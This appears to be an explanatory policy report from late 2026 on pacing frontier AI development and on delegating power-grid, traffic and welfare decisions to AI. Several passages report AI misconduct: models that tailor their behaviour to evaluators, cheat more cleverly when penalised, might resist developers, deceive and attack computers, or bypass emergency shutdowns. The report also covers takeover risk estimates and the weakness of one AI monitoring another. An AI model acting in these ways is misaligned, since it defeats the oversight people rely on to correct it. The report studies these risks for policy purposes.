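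In his November lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to want (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Training can make this worse, because models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, according to the published version of the lectures (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

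The human-level stage is useful because misbehaviour alerts developers to a problem, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how a more capable successor will behave when it has a real opportunity to resist its developers. This undermines the comparison with aeroplanes, which fail in the same ways whether or not an inspector is present. Small steps help somewhat, because a lesson from one system is more likely to hold for a slightly stronger system than for a far stronger one.

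Releases also increase competition, because they bring in money for the next model and show rivals what is possible. Rodriguez notes that each week a company holds back, a competitor can take its customers and its best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

A straight shot avoids the competition for customers but not the race to superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence also planned to go as fast as possible, and rivals who can't see what a secretive laboratory has built may assume it is ahead and hurry. If several companies attempted straight shots at once, none of them would know how much time it could spend on safety without falling behind.

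A brief stage may end before people can apply what they learn from it. Under international rules, air accident investigators should publish their final report within a year if they can, and airlines then need time to change equipment and training. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in only about six weeks. But if AI went from automating its own research to outperforming top experts in under a year, as Lifland and colleagues think it might, even six-week investigations would leave time for only a handful of corrections.

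The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI safely, the ability to judge its risks, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. A human-level stage can improve the first two, but it doesn't give anyone the power to slow down. Without that power, developers may discover a serious fault and build the next system anyway.

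### Whether the public would notice

The human-level stage could also pass inside the companies. METR's finding that AI progress had accelerated was based partly on models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders had been judging the pace from older ones. A company might finish a human-level model in January, use it privately for six months before releasing it, and have something far stronger by October. The public would then see only three months of a nine-month stage. If the company released nothing until October, it would in practice have taken a straight shot, whatever its official policy.

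Caution about releasing models can also leave the public knowing less about what AI can do. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had put new frontier releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. That protects the public from misuse, but people outside Anthropic wouldn't see any improvements it kept making to its models for internal work.

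Competition discourages secrecy, because a company can't sell its best models if it hides them. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The commercial race makes developers careless, but it also keeps the public fairly well informed. If releases slowed, the public would need another source of information.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Groups such as METR would have access similar to an employee's, covering training as well as finished models, and could publish what they found. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* mentions limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Those exceptions could matter a lot, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's report.

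### Proposals to stop or slow down

Some people want to stop AI development before the human-level stage, or partway through it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for stopping before human level. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that AI tools lacking at least one of the three can provide most of the benefits. He proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a system, along with strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems.

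The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) sets the limit higher. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably. The ban would permit human-level AI, perhaps for decades.

Uneven abilities make such a line hard to draw. In the six-skill example, the system was far beyond human experts in mathematics before it met the minimum for AGI, so a regulator who waited for it to exceed people at everything would act very late. Many copies of a permitted human-level system might also amount to a superintelligence. A limit on running systems, like Aguirre's, could address this only if it applied to all the copies together.

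In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, but not halt, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts: the resident evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify them. Coordination between competitors may break antitrust law, so governments would have to permit it. He also favours checkpoints, where the developer of a model that reaches a certain level of ability must have evidence of particular safety properties before going on.

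His second essay, published on 30 November, turned this into proposals for Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and governments. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles:

- Companies must assess risks before using a model internally as well as before selling it.
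- Government agencies or approved third parties test models and can block unacceptable ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successor.
- Regulators can stop the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without adequate protections.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that exempts safety research, so the newest model can spend two weeks on safety before it works on making AI more capable. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security.

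In the earlier model of AI research, ten doublings of software efficiency took 20 months at r = 2. If every doubling requires a new AI model, there are nine waits between them. Waits of 14 days would raise the total to roughly 24 months, and waits of 60 to 90 days to roughly 38 to 47 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because older models could keep working during each wait and a company could fit several doublings into one model. Still, a fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when people would need it most.

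Christiano wants a stronger measure, and wants it sooner. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of a disastrous AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. If developers went as fast and as carelessly as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He says these numbers are subjective and don't come from a model. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself.

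He argues that companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A company builds a model that looks dangerous and decides not to release it.
2. Another state steals the model, or the methods for making it.
3. The company now has a close rival that may take fewer precautions, so it can no longer afford to wait.

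A company that paused before building the model would not have such a dangerous model to lose. Amodei would rely on developers to slow down as models become more capable. Christiano doubts this would work unless security comes first. His argument for acting early doesn't depend on his one-in-three estimate being right, because better security takes time to build and would be useful on a slower timeline too.

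### Objections to slowing down

One fear is that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably end it, leaving only the steady improvement of computer chips. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

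Even on those assumptions, the result looks more like a long delay than a permanent end. On the trend Genewein and colleagues use, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes three years. If better hardware were the only source of growth, at 1.5-fold a year, it would take 17 years. If spending also fell by 90%, it would take about 23. A delay of two decades would still do serious harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a great many families could lose someone in the same way.

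Katja Grace thinks the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry to someone on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is fair if the danger is as near as Christiano believes, but someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% would reject it.

A pause could also hold back safety research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models weaker than the ones they worry about. This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because today's models already deceive, cheat and attack computers without being told to, which gives researchers plenty to study for a year or two. The objection would become stronger again if a pause lasted for decades.

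Others distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for the largest laboratories to protect them, since they can afford the lawyers and will help write the rules. Independent evaluators who can publish their findings would partly check both regulators and companies. They wouldn't address the complaint about lawyers, which applies to most regulation of expensive industries.

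International competition limits how long one company or country can wait. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. American companies could therefore delay briefly on their own and stay ahead, but a pause of several years would require an agreement with China that each side could check.

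Critics on the other side think Anthropic is doing too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example at the front, which encourages others to race too. A company can influence its industry from second place, so it doesn't need to lead to set an example.

### The position in early December 2026

California already required large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, but in early December 2026 no federal law required any of these measures, and President Trump opposed both pacing and binding rules. The November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate under its usual procedure, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the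 House. For an override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects winning that support to be very hard unless concern grows or the rules become much weaker. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones, which is close to what Christiano wants.

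Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. AI companies are continuing at different speeds. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then.

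## Power grids, traffic and other infrastructure run by AI

Machines already make many of the decisions that keep an electricity grid running. When lightning strikes a power line, a device called a relay disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second. Control software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. Engineers wrote the rules for both, so other engineers can check them. AI could extend machine control to decisions that need judgement and for which nobody has written a rule.

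### One decision in a control room

Suppose that at four in the afternoon a grid operator expects rising wind to overload the line between a windy coast and a city by seven. She can pay wind farms on the coast to produce less and a gas plant near the city to produce more, or she can change the switches at a substation so that some of the power takes another route.

A grid operator first has to know the present state of the grid. Instruments measure voltages and currents at thousands of points, but most control rooms have no direct readings of the output of rooftop solar panels. AI can estimate that output from the weather and past demand. This gives the operator a fuller picture, but the estimates may look just like measurements on her screen.

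Britain's grid operator has used an AI system from the non-profit Open Climate Fix that predicts solar power from satellite images of clouds. Better forecasts let an operator keep fewer power stations on standby, which saves money but leaves less in reserve when a forecast is badly wrong.

AI can also recommend what to do. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, has developed a tool called GridOptions that searches for switching plans and lets operators choose among them. Such a tool can examine far more plans than a person could. But it also determines which plans the operators consider, and if it misses a good one, they may never think of it.

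If the AI carries out the plan by sending the instructions itself, the operator can only veto them, and how useful her veto is depends on how much time she has. At 12 decisions an hour she has five minutes for each, but at 1,200 she has three seconds, so her approval means very little even if the rules still require it.

These steps give several stages of delegation:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
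|---|---|---|
| Information | Measures and forecasts | Choose an action and carry it out |
| Advice | Proposes an action | Approve or reject it before anything happens |
| Action with a veto | Acts unless somebody objects in time | Watch, and stop it if necessary |
| Action with later review | Acts at once | Examine the results afterwards |
| Action without review | Acts at once | Nothing, unless something visibly goes wrong |

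### What AI already does

Within two years, Google went from using AI to advise its data centre staff to letting it act autonomously. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), Richard Evans and Jim Gao described neural networks that learned from sensor records how pumps, chillers and other equipment affected energy use. The networks recommended settings, and the staff applied them. The energy used for cooling fell by 40%, but the staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort.

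Chris Gamble and Jim Gao described the autonomous version in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, it worked like this:

1. The AI reads thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chooses the combination that should use least while staying within safety limits.
3. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of limits and then carries them out.
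4. If the AI is too uncertain, or an operator takes over, ordinary control rules replace it.

Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, even though the developers had given up some savings by restricting the AI to a narrow range of settings. These figures come from Google, which both developed the system and used it. When DeepMind tried a similar approach in two commercial facilities, Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of only about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

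Cooling is fairly easy to hand over to AI because temperatures change slowly, the goal is easy to measure, and a bad decision affects only one site.

Grid operators have been more cautious. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to test a generative AI program called Genie, which would read notices about out-of-service equipment and help staff analyse them, though staff would still make the decisions. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced a partnership with Google and its sister project Tapestry to process applications from new power plants faster. Planners have months to check that kind of work. Both announcements described expected benefits and gave no measured results.

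The grid's customers and suppliers have gone further in letting software make decisions. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during high demand, by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs. Emerald AI helped run and report the trial, and the cluster used very little power compared with a whole grid. In Australia, battery owners use software that can change their offers to sell electricity every five minutes. AI could therefore decide when much of the power is supplied and used, even if human operators kept the final say in every control room.

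Some AI systems for city traffic give advice, while others act directly. Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to use them. In 2023 Google said the system could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at intersections by up to 10%. Those figures are for the best results, so the average must be lower. Boston later reported that stop-and-go traffic had fallen by more than half at some intersections. That result comes from a customer rather than Google, but it covers only a few places.

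In Hangzhou, the Chinese technology company Alibaba built a system called City Brain that could change traffic lights directly. Alibaba reported that traffic moved about 15% faster in a trial district. The city was also extending its metro in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

### When the goal leaves something out

A traffic system can do what its designers asked and still make a junction worse. Suppose new timings save 1,000 drivers six seconds each, or 100 minutes in total, but make 300 pedestrians wait another 25 seconds each, or 125 minutes. If the system counts only vehicles, it will record a saving of 100 minutes, even though drivers and pedestrians together lose 25 minutes.

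Human operators under pressure can also make the mistake of fixing one problem in a way that makes another more likely. Shortly before the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, power was swinging across the European grid. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the swings. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these steps also raised the voltage in Spain, and that high voltage brought the grid down.

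Designers can add limits, as Google did for cooling, but only for dangers they have thought of. More capable AI could make the remaining gaps more dangerous. If a system is told to minimise cost but not to preserve a safety margin, a more capable version will find more ways to cut costs by using up the margin. A superintelligence might recognise that its instructions were incomplete and ask about them, but that depends on whether it aims to do what people meant, as well as on its intelligence.

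### Events too fast for people

The Iberian blackout shows how little time people can have to react. It was the first in Europe caused by a runaway rise in voltage, and more than 50 million people lost power. The times in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by European grid operators and regulators, except for the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the last link, which come from POWER Magazine.

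| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW begin to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France disconnect |
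| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the separation from France came 5 seconds after that. An operator who noticed the first loss at once would have had only 24 seconds to understand an unfamiliar failure, choose a response and carry it out.

Each disconnection led to more because many of the power plants had been absorbing reactive power, the power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the grid's voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment.

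Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them.

Simple automatic equipment contributed, but the panel did not identify AI as a cause. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Both countries' emergency systems automatically cut off customers as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power and couldn't stop a rise in voltage.

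The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. A device that measures voltage and operates a switch doesn't need AI, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already deployable technology. The blackout is therefore good evidence for faster automation but much weaker evidence for putting AI in charge.

The case for AI is stronger for failures that nobody expects. Engineers had built the emergency systems for a familiar danger, and fixed rules can't adapt to a new one. A sufficiently capable AI might have recognised the voltage problem within a second or two and worked out a response. But nobody could check that response before it took effect, so people would have to decide in advance whether they trusted the system and what it must never do.

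### One fault in many places

Suppose 100 grid operators each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that they all fail that day is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero. Now suppose all 100 use the same AI, and a single fault has a 1% chance of stopping it everywhere. The chance that they all fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure, is then 1%.

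In both cases, an average of one operator fails each day. A regulator who looked only at each operator's reliability would see no difference between a system in which one region regularly needs help from the others and one in which every region fails together about once every 100 days.

Removing most of the shared causes helps less than one might expect. If each operator still fails 1% of the time but only a tenth of those failures come from a shared fault, the chance that everything fails together is about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the original 1%, but still far higher than 1 in 10^200.

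The security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind on 19 July 2024. Its software ran deep inside Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and received frequent updates about new threats. One update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of them couldn't restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The disruption was so severe because many important organisations used CrowdStrike.

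Data centres have created a similar problem for the grid. In July 2024, about 60 of them in northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time after a fault on a transmission line, suddenly cutting demand on the grid by around 1,500 MW. Many had protective equipment that disconnected them after three voltage dips within a minute, a rule that is sensible for one building but dangerous when 60 neighbours follow it. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres on PJM's grid dropped about twice as much demand within seconds in 2026. Again, the decisions didn't require AI, only many owners following similar rules.

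AI models from different companies may make the same mistakes, which would weaken the safeguard of using several. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four possible answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made particularly similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

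That weakens plans to have one AI check another. Suppose the first makes a bad decision 5% of the time and the second misses 5% of bad decisions. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of decisions are bad ones that get through. If the second shares half of the first's mistakes and misses all of those, at least 2.5% get through, ten times as many. The study used test questions, not grid decisions, so it can't give the true figure for a control room. But it does show that the fact that two AIs come from different companies is poor evidence that their errors are independent. A simple voltage limit that engineers wrote themselves may be a better check on an AI than another AI.

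Companies can also release an update to a few sites first. This would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because that fault crashed so many machines at once. Staged release works less well when a fault appears only in unusual conditions.

### The outages of November 2026

An accident in American air traffic control shows this limit. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped most US flights after a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded its network with messages. Controllers reported unreliable radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the problem affected both primary and backup lines. Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without trouble, according to Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*.

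The FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician had tried and failed to install the router in October, then forced it through on his second attempt without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router. The findings are preliminary, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, but neither explanation involves a decision by AI.

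Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had outages within a few days, and some people suspected AI. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI was probably responsible, but he was repeating the opinion of an unnamed person in the technology industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The director of national intelligence called the outages separate events associated with maintenance and technical changes.

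AI may have contributed indirectly, because it has made security flaws much easier to find and so given companies far more repairs to make. Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, report that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive told them that emergency repairs often go into essential systems within hours, without full testing. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also attributes some of the failures to repairs of flaws that AI had found.

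This explanation is plausible for some of the outages, but it doesn't fit the FAA's, which happened while technicians were replacing copper wire with fibre. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026) that nobody had fully explained anything. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) says the outages were probably unconnected but may reveal shared weaknesses.

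If the explanation is right, AI found flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. Engineers in a control room would have the same problem if AI proposed changes faster than they could test them.

### What superintelligence could add

A superintelligence might be most useful long before an emergency. It could simulate the grid under millions of combinations of weather, faults and equipment settings, and tell engineers which ones lead to a blackout. Before the blackout in Spain, it might have identified the plants whose protective equipment would disconnect them too early. Engineers would have months to check such a warning by inspecting the plants. Used this way, the AI would only give advice but would still provide much of the benefit.

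During an emergency, a superintelligence could consider the whole grid at once. The Spanish operators dealt with power swings and then faced high voltage, whereas a superintelligence could look for an action that reduced both dangers. Adding separate automatic rules doesn't guarantee this, because one device's response can cause problems for another.

It is hard to find out whether such a system is reliable enough to be put in control. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one AI-caused blackout every 20 years. If blackouts occur at random, a system that just misses this standard has about a 5% chance (e^(−60/20)) of running for 60 years without one. The regulator would therefore need about 60 years without an AI-caused blackout to be 95% confident that the system meets the standard.

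Thirty grids using the same AI could gather 60 years of combined experience with it in two years. But a fault in the AI could then affect all thirty, and the 60-year figure holds only if the grids meet different conditions and fail independently. If a new model replaced the AI, at least some of that experience would no longer count.

Operators can learn faster in simulations, or by letting the AI make recommendations that they compare with what happened. But a simulation can only test the failures its designers included, and the Iberian blackout was a new kind of failure. Comparing recommendations with real events takes time, and operators would have little of it if AI stayed at human level only briefly.

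### What it could not overcome

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that what AI can do will depend heavily on its interfaces with the physical world as well as on computing power. An AI can't measure the output of a rooftop solar panel that has no sensor, or send more power through a line than the line can carry. After the Iberian blackout, Spain didn't finish restoring its transmission system until about four the next morning. Several attempts to restart parts of the grid failed, so better decisions could have shortened the restoration, but crews would still have had to start power plants and reconnect the network piece by piece.

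Weather sets another limit, because it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, its size after t days is

e × 2^(t/T)

Measurements ten times as accurate therefore add only about 3.3 × T days to a useful forecast. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that such an improvement would extend forecasts by up to five days, which corresponds to a doubling time, T, of about a day and a half. Further tenfold improvements would eventually add much less, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow faster. Zhang and colleagues put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at roughly two weeks.

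The true limit of weather forecasting may be later. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), got useful forecasts beyond 30 days from DeepMind's GraphCast model. However, they chose the starting conditions using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't know. Their result suggests that better measurements could improve forecasts more than Zhang and colleagues thought, but it doesn't show that intelligence can replace those measurements.

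An ASI probably couldn't predict in January which power line a June thunderstorm will hit. It could still run a grid well by keeping reserves and correcting its plan as conditions changed, as Google's data-centre cooling system does every five minutes. Chaos is a bigger problem for plans that people can't easily revise, such as where to build a power station.

Some problems also have too many solutions to check. If 100 power plants can each be on or off, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years, and ten more plants would multiply that by 1,024. Grid operators already get close to the best schedule with methods that skip most combinations. If today's schedule costs 0.1% more than the best possible one, a perfect optimiser can save only about 0.1% on that task.

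Traffic is also hard to predict because drivers respond to predictions. If an AI tells every driver that a road is clear, many will take it and it will soon be congested. A system that chose every driver's route could account for this, but only as long as drivers followed its directions.

### Official guidance on industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on using AI in industrial control systems, which operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them.

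CISA highlights two risks. First, a model of a plant can become inaccurate as the plant changes. An AI that learned how a water pump behaves when new may give bad instructions once the pump is worn, even though nobody has changed the software. Second, AI may bypass a safety process. For example, an AI assigned to keep a factory running could treat an emergency shutdown as an obstacle.

The agencies advise owners to understand the AI, consider whether they need it, make clear who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They warn against using language models for safety decisions. They also recommend designs in which a plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no route back into the plant's controls. In practice, this limits the AI to providing information or advice.

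Human oversight works well for decisions that can wait an hour, but a grid can collapse in 24 seconds, so fail-safe equipment has to protect the grid from events that fast. Engineers can build voltage limits and emergency switches that are separate from the AI and simple enough to test completely. The settings on those devices would also need to match the rest of the grid, and in April 2025 the settings at many of Spain's power plants did not.

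## Public services and economic planning run by AI

A benefits office usually has weeks to decide a claim, so its staff have time to check what an AI proposes, whereas a power grid can collapse in 24 seconds. But the volume of claims makes checking difficult, because a national office makes millions of decisions a year. The people it wrongs may not realise that it made a mistake, or know how to contest it.

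### One claim, from form to appeal

Suppose a cleaner with irregular hours applies for help with her rent. AI could do part of the work at every step:

| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Read her payslips and find her tax and housing records | It mixes up her record with that of another woman with the same name |
| Working out entitlement | Apply the rules to her income and household | It mistakes her lodger for her partner and counts his income |
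| Choosing claims to investigate | Estimate the chance that a claim is false | It flags her because her earnings vary, as most cleaners' do |
| Deciding and explaining | Refuse the claim and write the letter | The letter gives a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal |
| Hearing an appeal | Summarise the case for a reviewer, or decide it | It relies on the same faulty record |

Much of the work of assessing benefit claims is arithmetic that ordinary software has done for decades. AI is useful mainly where somebody has to judge the evidence, for example to decide whether a claimant's lodger is really their partner.

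The law usually holds a person or a department responsible for the result. Australian social security law treats a computer program's decision as the department head's own, so the cleaner at least knows whom to appeal against, although that official has never seen her case. The company that supplied the AI may owe the department compensation under their contract, but she can't enforce that contract.

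European Union law goes further and gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An office therefore probably can't avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the AI recommends.

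### Ten years of appeals

An office that makes 10 million decisions a year with an error rate of 0.5% wrongs 50,000 people a year. If its appeals staff can hear 5,000 cases a year, they need ten years to deal with each year's mistakes. The error rate would have to fall to 0.05% before they could keep up, even if nobody appealed against a correct decision.

The official figures might show no backlog, because many people don't appeal. If one in ten of the people wronged appeals, the staff hear every case within the year, but the other 45,000 are left with the wrong decision.

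An AI could hear all 50,000 appeals in days, but it might make the same mistakes as the first system and uphold its wrong decisions. The cleaner needs a person or a system that will review her record independently.

When software makes the same error for every claimant, one successful appeal could lead to the correction of every case if the office is required to look for the other people affected. In Australia, the department did not look for them.

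### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency automated its search for overpaid benefits in a scheme known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The agency's software divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads her A$26,000 of earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The agency asks her to explain the difference, and if she can't find her old payslips, it sends her a bill.

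In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's incomes to calculate debts might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department kept averaging other people's incomes until late 2019.

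In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts for a system that punished small mistakes as if they were fraud. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had received €15,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, which brings the promised compensation to at least €1.2 billion.

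The Dutch authority also used a program that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials who examined high-scoring cases received no reason for the score.

Neither scandal involved advanced AI. Robodebt's calculations required only division. The Dutch program learned from past cases, but it was primitive compared with a language model, and the all-or-nothing rule came from how people interpreted the law.

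### What greater intelligence would fix

A better system could have avoided Robodebt's calculation error by getting fortnightly pay records from employers. It could also have noticed that the student's earnings stopped the day her job ended. Greater intelligence would help a lot with mistakes of this kind, though any competent clerk with the payslips could also have avoided them.

The Dutch rule would have done more harm with better AI. If 10,000 parents make small paperwork mistakes and investigators find 1,000 of them, the rule ruins 1,000 families. An AI that found all 10,000 and applied the rule correctly would ruin ten times as many, even though its measured accuracy would be excellent.

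People had warned about the schemes in both countries. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, concluded in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors didn't act on it. A superintelligence might also warn the minister that the rule was unjust, but governments that expect money from a scheme have a reason to ignore such advice, whoever gives it. An AI's warning might be harder to dismiss if the public could read it too.

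Courts could end Robodebt because it was unlawful, but a government can often change the law. For this reason, Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that superintelligence run by governments would be much more dangerous than superintelligence run by companies, which must obey laws that others make. The point about lawmaking is good, but the comparison with companies is less convincing, since voters can remove a government and most people have no vote in a company.

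### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, promised to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government would introduce the agents in phases and assess their performance. It would also assess ministers on how quickly they adopted the agents.

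The first agents, launched in May, were more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps purchasing teams find suppliers, another that checks data for tax audits, a third that finds information for customer service staff, and a fourth that manages IT services and helps technical teams. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that the Cabinet also chose the services for the first phase. But the project's work on policy and strategy began only in August, with a workshop for about 100 officials, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

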